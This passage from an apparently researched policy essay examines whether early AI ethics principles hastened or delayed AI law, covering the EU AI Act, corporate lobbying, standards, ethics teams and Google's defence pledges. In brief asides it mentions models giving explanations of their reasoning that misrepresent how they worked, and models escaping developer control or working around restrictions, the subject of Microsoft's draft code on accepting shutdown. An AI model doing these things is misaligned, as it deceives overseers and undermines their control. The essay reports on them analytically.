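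Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because some may not have used such software and others may have decided that their software did not substantially assist anyone's judgement. The law leaves that decision to the employer, and an outsider cannot check it. An employer with a poor ratio also has a reason to decide that the law does not apply, because a published result could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination.

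In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two between July 2023 and June 2025. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they do not know exists, and even those who tried might have failed, since the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls on the subject. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

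These were potential violations, and the auditors had no power to decide whether the law covered each tool. But the two counts for the same 32 companies, one and 17, are too far apart to be explained by borderline cases alone. Employers could ignore the law at little risk even though it had a precise test, a named regulator and daily penalties.

The AI Act closes part of this gap. It too lets a provider decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But the provider must document that decision, register the system in an EU database and show its reasoning to the authorities on request. Systems that profile people, as much hiring software does, cannot use the exemption. From December 2027, regulators in Europe should therefore at least know which companies have declared themselves exempt, something New York's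 regulator did not know.

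## Did the principles speed up or delay binding law?

The EU adopted the AI Act in May 2024, five years after its expert group published the ethics guidelines. This is roughly the order we would expect if principles prepare the way for law. A critic of ethics washing could argue from the same dates that the Commission would have proposed a law in 2019 if it had not asked for guidelines first. A third possibility is that worry about AI produced both documents, and the Act would have arrived at about the same time anyway. The dates fit all three accounts, which differ only on what would have happened without the guidelines.

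Earlier events in Brussels provide limited evidence of delay. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission for legislation on robots and AI, and in April 2018 the Commission responded with plans for ethics guidelines and a review of liability rules. But Parliament had mainly wanted rules on who pays when a robot causes harm, which are very different from the AI Act. Even in early 2019, a general AI law was not the obvious next step. Renda (2019), reporting on a task force at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, looked for existing rules that AI might make obsolete "rather than advocating radical change".

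In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. The expert group had recommended exploring binding rules only three weeks before, so its work may have contributed to the promise. But she also needed votes from a Parliament that had wanted legislation for two years. The Commission produced a white paper within the 100 days and proposed the bill 14 months later.

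### One text, six outcomes

Comparing countries is more informative, because governments that endorsed the principles in 2019 later took different approaches to binding law. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea, Japan and most EU member states endorsed the OECD principles on 22 May 2019, and the EU itself endorsed the G20 version that June.

| Jurisdiction | General AI law | Can anyone penalise a breach? |
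|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, adopted May 2024 | Yes, but not yet for the high-risk duties |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, passed December 2024, in force January 2026 | Yes, after a grace period of at least a year |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, passed May 2025 | No |
| United Kingdom | None by the end of 2025 | – |
| Canada | None by the end of 2025; a bill lapsed that January | – |
| United States (federal) | None by late November 2026 | – |

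The EU was best placed to pass binding law. It already had product-safety and data-protection laws to build on, and the Commission wanted to prevent member states from writing separate AI laws that would split the single market.

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI law by 260 votes to 1 on 26 December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching the president. Members had merged 19 bills into one. It combined duties for high-impact and generative AI with support for the industry, which made the bill easy for both main parties to back. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

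Eleven days after the Korean vote, Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as Canada's prime minister and suspended Parliament, which ended the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill had been before Parliament since June 2022, and critics had complained that it left most of the important definitions to later regulations. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister in May 2025, said the government would put less emphasis on regulation. Canada's binding rule on automated decisions by federal departments had taken effect in April 2019, before the OECD adopted its principles.

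Japan's law directs companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate and give advice, but it contains no penalties. It therefore does not reach the "binding law" stage on the scale used here. The government preferred to rely on guidelines and existing statutes.

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government set out five AI principles, drawing on the OECD's, and asked existing regulators to apply them. Ministers at first declined to put the principles into statute because they thought rigid legal duties could hold back innovation. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

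In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 legally required developers of very large models to report their safety tests to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress has passed narrower laws, such as a 2025 law against publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent.

The OECD text cannot explain why these six diverged, since all of them had endorsed it or its G20 version. Elections, existing law and the strength of legislative majorities explain much more. But the principles could still have affected all six equally. For example, if endorsing them had delayed legislation by two years in every country, the delay would not be visible in the table. Detecting such an effect requires a comparison with countries that did not endorse the principles.

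Vietnam and Kazakhstan were not among the 42 governments that endorsed the OECD principles in May 2019, but both passed general AI laws in late 2025, ahead of the United States, Britain and Canada. A country therefore did not need to endorse the principles in 2019 to legislate. The two cases show little else, because both countries could learn from the EU's AI Act and had joined in adopting UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. By then almost every country had accepted some set of principles. Du found growing emphasis on regulation in the EU, the United States and China, which could reflect the principles or a shared worry about the technology.

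### What companies asked for in Brussels

Lobbying records are better evidence of what companies wanted, though not of what they achieved. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) uses documents from freedom-of-information requests to show what OpenAI told EU officials working on the AI Act. In September 2022, four years after publishing its Charter, the company sent them a seven-page paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves. OpenAI also wanted legislators to drop an amendment covering systems whose output could pass for human work, and to exempt uses such as drafting job descriptions.

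Microsoft and Google, which had their own AI principles, had already made a similar argument, that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that apply a model to a high-risk use rather than on those that build it. There is a reasonable case for this, since the builder may not know that a customer is using its model to screen job applicants, but it would also have moved most of the cost onto others.

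The version that Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It left out the amendment OpenAI disliked and contained an exemption close to the one OpenAI wanted. It also added separate duties for developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products depend, and OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported this addition. Other companies had made similar requests, so OpenAI may not have caused any of these changes.

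In part of its paper, OpenAI used voluntary measures to argue against a specific legal duty, which comes close to what critics of ethics washing describe. It set out its safeguards at length and then appeared to suggest that they should be enough to keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of Access Now summarised this as "trust us to self-regulate". However, OpenAI did not ask the EU to abandon or postpone the Act, and in May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems.

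Industry asked for delays later. In June 2025 the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, urged the EU to pause the Act. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year delay. The 2026 amendment delayed the rules for listed uses such as hiring by 16 months. The early principles are hard to blame for this, since Mistral was founded in 2023 and most of the other signatories played little part in writing them.

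### What companies asked for in Washington

In the United States the argument has mostly been about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 a budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. All four companies had helped found the Partnership on AI in 2016, and their reported lobbying is the best evidence that companies with principles tried to hold back law in general, not just improve its wording. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

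The campaign continued but had little success in the legislatures. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though this depends on the group's assumptions about how fast companies adopt AI. CCIA also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but the governor signed it. The White House was more receptive, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

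In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to exempt developers from state rules in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. By June 2026, OpenAI (2026) supported the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois in its public policy agenda and wanted Congress to require federal evaluation of the most capable models. It still wanted preemption of state laws on the same risks, but only once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. But when Massachusetts legislators considered an AI safety bill, OpenAI objected to the wording and suggested a requirement closer to Illinois's, while Anthropic backed the bill, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported.

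Anthropic was founded in 2021, too late to have issued a statement in these years, but its lobbying shows how a voluntary practice can give a company a reason to want law. It supported California's bill partly because the bill would hold all large developers to practices that it and others already followed. Anthropic argued that without such a law, laboratories might have growing incentives to "dial back their own safety" programmes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still preferred a national standard but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Supporters of soft law should find this encouraging, because a company that follows a costly voluntary rule gains when its competitors have to follow it too.

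### The Anthropic draft

In June 2026 Anthropic went considerably further, asking for governments to have the power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It also asked Congress not to override state rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law, Reuters reported in the Miami Herald.

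On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

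Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving it available. Hashim credited the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, loss of containment and AI that automates AI research.

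*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the bill represented the proposals the company had advocated since June. The general outline matches, but the power to block models is much narrower than the June proposal suggested. After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Anthropic was asking for binding law that would apply to its own products, and for strong protection against the government that would enforce it.

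Whether companies wanted law may not have mattered much by then. In September 2026, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that technology executives were asking for rules that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to write. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In late November, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors were still rewriting it so that it would not override stronger state laws. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

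### How large was the effect?

The most recent voluntary promise that may have taken the place of a law is an accord that Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, external audits and board oversight. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes its concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. The House of Lords committee had hoped for much the same from its AI code in 2018. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that the Speaker of the House pledged "steady hands" but no legislation on the day of the signing. The accord could give Congress a reason to wait, but it cannot explain why the eleven bills had already stalled.

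Britain provides better evidence of delay. The government's impact assessment for the 2023 white paper compared several options, including doing nothing and creating a central AI regulator with new legal powers. Ministers chose principles. If they would otherwise have created the regulator, the principles delayed law by years. But the government disliked the idea of new legal duties, so it seems more likely that it would have done nothing.

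The argument that the principles sped up binding law is strongest for the EU, where the Commission could start from the guidelines' list of requirements. This probably saved some drafting time. It cannot have saved much time in the three years of negotiation after the proposal, when legislators spent a great deal of effort on general-purpose models, which the guidelines had barely touched.

Sudden alarm can move legislators faster than either. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported that this had alarmed some members of Congress and that a Senate bill was gaining support. Congress had still passed no such law by late November.

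Most plausibly, the principles brought the EU's law forward slightly, may have delayed Britain's, and made no detectable difference to the timing of federal law in the United States. The evidence for a large effect in either direction is weak. The evidence on lobbying is stronger, but most of it concerns how much a law should cover or which government should write it, and companies rarely cited their early principles as a reason to have no law.

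Internal government papers could change this assessment. Commission files from 2018 might show that officials had been preparing a general AI law and set it aside in favor of the guidelines, which would be good evidence of delay. British cabinet papers might show which option ministers ranked second. American states could also be compared with one another, since they deal with the same companies and all lack a federal law to rely on. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. A researcher could check whether legislatures that had endorsed principles, as California's did in 2018, passed such bills sooner than those of similar states that had not. The researcher could also check how often companies that testified against the bills offered their own principles as the alternative.

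## Did standards and company procedures put the principles into daily work?

Mittelstadt and others thought the principle statements had failed because nobody had worked out what they required or made anyone answerable for them. Standards bodies and companies could have fixed both problems without waiting for a law, and by 2026 they had written many procedures. It is less clear whether developers built different products as a result, or whether companies would have followed the procedures if they had not expected a law.

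### How a standard turns a value into steps

IEEE 7000, from 2021, is the most general of the standards that IEEE developed alongside *Ethically Aligned Design*. It describes a design process and leaves the choice of values to the team using it. The team first works out how people will use the planned system and whom it will affect. It asks those people, or others who can speak for them, what benefits and harms they expect, using prompts about consequences, duties and character. It then ranks the values that come up, turns each into requirements for the system, and records which value each requirement comes from.

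A team building hiring software, for instance, might hear from parents who fear that a career break will count against them. It could record this as a concern about fairness and require that a break for childcare never lower an applicant's score. It could then test the software with pairs of CVs identical except for the break. This turns "fairness", which is too general to test, into something an engineer can check. But a team that consulted different people might follow the standard just as well and never think of career breaks.

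The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, on instructions from Congress. The framework describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which overlap heavily with the OECD's principles, and divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. To follow it, the hiring company would make someone responsible for the risks, list the people the software could harm, measure how often it selects members of each group, and decide what to do about the results. NIST does not set an acceptable level of risk, so the company could record a poor result for women and keep using the software, as it could under New York City's hiring law.

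Under Texas's 2025 AI law, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can have a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. Marchant had expected courts to use IEEE's standards in a similar way. But official guidance can change with the government. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

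ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out a management system for AI. Under it, an organisation adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, and assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people. It goes through a list of 38 controls and justifies any it leaves out. It also audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside auditor can then check this work and issue a certificate.

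### What a certificate covers

An ISO 42001 certificate covers the organisation and its procedures. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) compares it with ISO 9001, under which an auditor certifies a company's quality management without specifying what any particular product must do. The AI Act instead sets duties for each high-risk system, such as what the system must log. A vendor could hold the certificate, record the problem with career breaks as its procedures require, and sell the software unchanged if its own policy allowed that.

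Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied a startup that already had the certificate and employed about ten people in development and related roles. They drew 14 requirements from the AI Act and asked the developers in a workshop how to meet them. The developers thought they already met some of the requirements, and prioritized those that helped users or made their own work easier. They saw requirements that mainly served outside verification as box-ticking.

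This was one small company, and Jarvers was also its AI governance officer. But it is a fair example of voluntary governance work, because its products were not high-risk and no regulator required the paperwork. The developers were least interested in the records that an outsider would need to hold the company to account.

### Transparency, from a principle to a button

*Ethically Aligned Design* demanded that the basis of any decision be discoverable. It also recommended standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency", and suggested that a home robot might have a button that makes it explain what it has just done. In response, IEEE set up a working group chaired by the roboticist Alan Winfield. The group's standard, IEEE 7001, applies to robots and to software such as chatbots and medical diagnosis systems.

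The group first identified five audiences that need the information: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The scale for users works as follows.

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Documentation with general principles and examples of how the system will behave |
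| 2 | Interactive training in which the user can rehearse working with the system |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and the context |

Suppose a robot in a care home stops in a corridor with a resident's lunch. At level 1, a nurse can read in the manual that the robot stops for obstacles. At level 3, she can press a button and learn that it has detected a person ahead. At level 4, she can also ask what it would do if someone fell in front of it. A buyer can specify a level before the developer builds the robot, and an assessor can later test whether the robot reaches it. Nurses and accident investigators have separate scales, so a robot that gives nurses good explanations may score badly on the investigators'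 scale if it keeps no log.

This is about as complete a translation of a principle into a standard as exists, and the standard almost certainly came from the recommendation in *Ethically Aligned Design*. But the principle applied to every decision of every system, while the standard lets a buyer, regulator or developer choose the level of transparency. Checking that a system gives an explanation is also easier than checking that the explanation is true. A language model can give a fluent account of its reasoning that does not match how it produced the answer. On the five-stage scale, this kind of transparency has reached the stage of a technical standard, but the AI Act does not require companies to use the standard.

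### Europe's late standards

To link standards to law, the European Commission asks a standards body for a standard that supports a particular law, reviews the result, and lists it in the EU's Official Journal if it is good enough. A company that follows such a "harmonised" standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding legal duties. These standards are supposed to define what phrases like "sufficiently representative" data mean in practice.

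The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second that August, according to the European Parliament. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, gained legal effect only in October 2026. The Commission announced it on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development that month. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models and instead points companies to a code of practice for those.

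EN 18286 covers the quality-management system that a provider of high-risk AI must run. The first harmonised standard under the AI Act was therefore again about how a company organises its work. Standards on subjects closer to the 2019 guidelines, such as data, human oversight and accuracy, were still missing.

The Substack newsletter adamleonsmith gives several reasons for the delay. The standards were complex, the standards bodies had limited resources and a tight timetable, and the joint committee in charge was one of the largest and most diverse in memory, which made consensus slow. The Commission had also asked for standards on questions nobody had yet solved. That supports the critics who thought the principles lacked methods, since a committee can hardly standardise a test for fairness before experts agree on one. AI is not unusual in facing such delays, though. The newsletter mentions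 a cement standard whose revision had gone on for more than a decade.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the final formal vote on a standard if the public consultation went well, and to leave any comments for the next version. These measures saved time by giving the wider committee less influence over the text. CEN and CENELEC hoped to have the standards by the end of 2026.

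The delay matters particularly to smaller companies, because finding another way to demonstrate compliance costs more. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral, for *European AI Standards* (2025), which calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone" of efficient compliance.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained that a few large companies dominated the drafting. It asked the Commission who employed the experts, and the Commission's staff said they had no documents showing this. By contrast, the names of the 52 members of the 2018 expert group were public.

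The European Commission said that standard-setting is a private, market-driven activity and that it may not dictate the technical content. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work as observers without a vote, and the Commission can refuse to list a finished standard. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The complaint concerns a choice about values, because whoever decides how much bias in a dataset is acceptable also decides what the fairness principle means in practice.

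### What 161 studies found inside companies

The broadest evidence about daily work comes from the review by Deng and colleagues. They searched databases in computing and other disciplines, followed citations in both directions, and read all 161 papers themselves. The papers date from 2019 to August 2025, and each reports research with people who work on AI in industry.

Many developers in the early studies had never tested a system for fairness. Those who had often did so after a public incident, or because a single employee cared about fairness. Some found biases "by happenstance", and others began informal checks after casual conversations at work. Companies often kept no record of why a team had chosen certain data or measures, so later teams struggled to interpret the results.

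Researchers who published from 2023 onwards found more organised work. Companies had created specialist roles, from responsible-AI engineers to policy analysts, and some had in-house procedures for testing fairness. Product teams considered bias earlier, sometimes while still deciding what problem a system should solve. In a few companies, managers had begun to count good documentation when measuring employees' performance. Developers were also using public toolkits that many of their predecessors had never heard of. Some companies had adapted NIST's framework to their own work.

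Most of this contrast comes from comparing different people at different companies. One of the better studies avoids that problem by using interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They reported a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is still evidence of what they perceived, and the growth in press coverage of AI may have influenced them.

More than 120 of the papers found that practitioners still lacked expertise or training, and more than 120 mentioned that companies gave the work low priority. Some developers ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. A 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that organisations still struggled to apply the guidelines that large technology companies had published. Startups struggled most because they had little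 time or money to spare.

Four of the studies asked practitioners to rank the principles, and privacy came first in all four. Deng and colleagues attribute this to privacy law, which is probably part of the explanation. Privacy was already the main concern that developers raised in the early studies, and Europeans often said they had learned about it from the GDPR. But none of this evidence compares places with and without privacy laws. One of the four surveys also found that the general public gave privacy higher priority than practitioners did, even though the public has no legal duties to meet.

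There is some evidence against the view that methods and accountability could have worked without legislation. Developers took most seriously the principle that a regulator could enforce with large fines. Employees also used the prospect of regulation to persuade managers to pay for work on fairness and transparency, and companies created roles and policies before the new rules applied. The improvement after 2023 coincided with the final negotiations on the AI Act, so it is hard to tell how much companies would have done without it.

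The review provides limited evidence about daily work. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers, with an average of 27 participants, and only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. About 130 papers included participants from the United States, and only nine included any from Asia. Most papers covered older kinds of machine learning, and the review calls for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic and similar laboratories. The review also cannot be used to test the prediction that fairness advanced more than environmental impact, because the environment was not one of the main topics it set out to cover.

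Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft developed Fairlearn, one of the toolkits whose growing use the review reports. The authors nevertheless warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company creates committees and documents that satisfy a regulator without changing the company's decisions. Earlier research found this pattern in the personnel departments that American employers set up in response to anti-discrimination law.

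### Councils and ethics teams

A procedure also needs people with the authority to apply it. On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on hard cases under its AI principles. The members included Floridi and Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. Even if the council had succeeded, its role was only advisory, and Google would still have made every decision.

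Internal teams lasted longer, but several lost their leaders or were disbanded. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. Google fired the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, two months later. Twitter cut its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. In November 2023, Meta broke up its responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI.

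Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, but dismissed a separate ethics and society team that helped product designers work out how to apply them. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020, shrank to seven in a 2022 reorganisation, and lost the rest in March 2023. Former members told Platformer that product teams often could not see how the principles applied to their work, and that explaining this had been the ethics team's job.

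Several of the cuts came during large layoffs across the industry, and the companies said other teams would continue the work, so the cuts alone do not prove that companies had stopped caring. Deng and colleagues found that specialist roles became more common in the same years, though they describe some of these jobs as fragile and insecure. Companies could abolish their own overseers whenever they liked, while a hospital cannot dismiss the licensing board that oversees its doctors. That power matters more than the companies' motives to the view that principles failed because they lacked detail and accountability.

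### Microsoft's standard and its draft code

The rules that survived at Microsoft are unusually detailed. The second version of its Responsible AI Standard, published in June 2022, has 17 goals under six principles, with steps that product teams must follow for each goal. For fairness, a team identifies the groups that might get worse service, tests the system's performance for each, and sets criteria for release, including any limit on the gap between groups. The company chooses the numbers itself, but an internal reviewer can at least check whether a team set any and whether the product met them.

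Microsoft announced at the same time that it would withdraw the features of its face-analysis service that inferred a person's emotions, gender or age. New customers could no longer use them, and existing customers had a year to stop. It also began to require customers to apply for access to facial recognition. The withdrawal is some of the best evidence that a principle changed what a company sold, since customers were using the features and the EU did not adopt its ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools until two years later. However, Microsoft probably lost little, and the EU had already proposed the AI Act, with its heavy duties on biometric systems, a year earlier.

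Companies did not always follow detailed procedures when a release was urgent. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine with GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. The board was supposed to review such releases, a rule specific enough for outsiders to recognise the breach, but they learned of it only from a former OpenAI employee, more than a year after the test.

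In September 2026 Microsoft released a second kind of document, about how models should behave. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a draft for public consultation. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above a model's capability and finishing a task. The draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around a restriction.

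These demands are much easier to test than the 2016 tenets of the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft helped to found. An evaluator can give a model a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, then count how often the model breaks the rule. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it was still a proposal in December 2026. The draft covers only the company's in-house MAI models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*), and many of Microsoft's customers use models from other developers.

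### Did products change?

Companies mostly report on their procedures. Microsoft, for example, disclosed that its reviewers of sensitive uses received about 300 cases in 2023. That shows the reviewers were busy, but to judge the reviews' effect, a reader would need to know how many of the products were changed, delayed or never released.

Outside tests of the products are better evidence. Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that classified people's gender from photographs and published the results in February 2018. The software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test that August and added two companies.

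| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Microsoft, IBM and Amazon had all endorsed the Partnership on AI's tenets. Microsoft and IBM improved a great deal within months of being publicly tested by outsiders, while Amazon, which had not been tested, still had an error rate close to IBM's original one. This is not a proper experiment, because it covers only five companies and has no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos. The companies may also have worked mainly on the weaknesses that the first test exposed. Even so, the comparison suggests that publicity about a specific failure led to more improvement than a shared principle did, without a law requiring it.

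That supports the view that accountability can come from outside government. But it depended on researchers who had access to the products and chose to test them, and the testing has to continue. A job applicant cannot buy an employer's screening software to test how it treats people like them.

In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) argues that the IEEE 7000 series, NIST's framework and the AI Act often lack controls that a company can enforce at every stage of development, and proposes a more automatic check. A model could not move to the next stage unless it met set limits on performance and fairness, passed legal checks, and stayed within a carbon and water budget. The paper includes a plan for testing the design but no results. If a company adopted the design, records of which models failed, and whether managers let them through anyway, would be much more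 useful than a count of reviews.

Speech recognition would be a good place to look for a longer-term effect. In 2020, researchers at Stanford tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft cited the study when it published its 2022 standard, and said it had since sought advice from a sociolinguist and begun to collect more varied speech. If repeating the test on current products showed that Microsoft had narrowed the gap more than companies with weaker procedures, that would be fairly strong evidence that the standard had improved a product.

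## Did companies keep their pledges on weapons and surveillance?

A single contract can break a promise not to build weapons, so such a promise should be easier to check than whether a speech system has become fairer, which takes repeated experiments. The best-known example is Google's June 2018 list of applications it said it would not pursue.

Google's list of pledges came out of the protest over Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyze drone footage. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, and Google let the contract lapse.

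The principles may have cost Google business for a while. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also lacked some necessary government certifications, so it might have lost anyway. By the end of 2022 Google was one of four companies sharing the successor contract, which the weapons pledge did not clearly forbid.

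### From a prohibition to "should not"

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list from its website. In a post that day about the global competition for leadership in AI, James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. That is a reason to do more defence work, but less of a reason to drop the surveillance pledge, which had ruled out only surveillance that breaches internationally accepted norms.

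Five months later, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the paperwork, which Biddle obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

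Google still turned some work down. On 11 February 2026 it told the government it was leaving a $100 million prize contest for software that would convert spoken commands into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. It cited a lack of resources, but according to internal records that Bloomberg reviewed, it withdrew after an ethics review. A year after Google deleted the prohibition, its review process could apparently still stop a project close to what the prohibition had covered. However, the prize was small for a company of Google's size, and outsiders learned of the review only because someone showed Bloomberg the records.

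In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". People in the industry call this an any-lawful-use clause. Google has not published the agreement, and The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* traced the phrase to a single anonymous source. Later reports gave more of the wording.

| | 2018 principles | Principles since February 2025 | Classified agreement, as reported |
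|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy AI for weapons or other technology whose principal purpose is to injure people | No specific limit | Gemini "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control" |
| Surveillance | Google will not design or deploy AI for surveillance that breaches internationally accepted norms | No specific limit | Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance |
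| Who decides | Google | Google | The government, if the use is lawful |

The 2018 wording covered Google's own conduct, while the 2026 wording covers the customer's and does not oblige the customer to do anything. In a contract, "shall not" normally creates a duty that the other party can enforce in court. "Should not" and "is not intended for" usually express only an expectation, and a court would need some other term to treat them as a duty.

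The other reported terms of Google's agreement make that harder. Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. In Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, explains that if a safeguard in the model blocks something lawful that the government wants to do, Google has to remove it.

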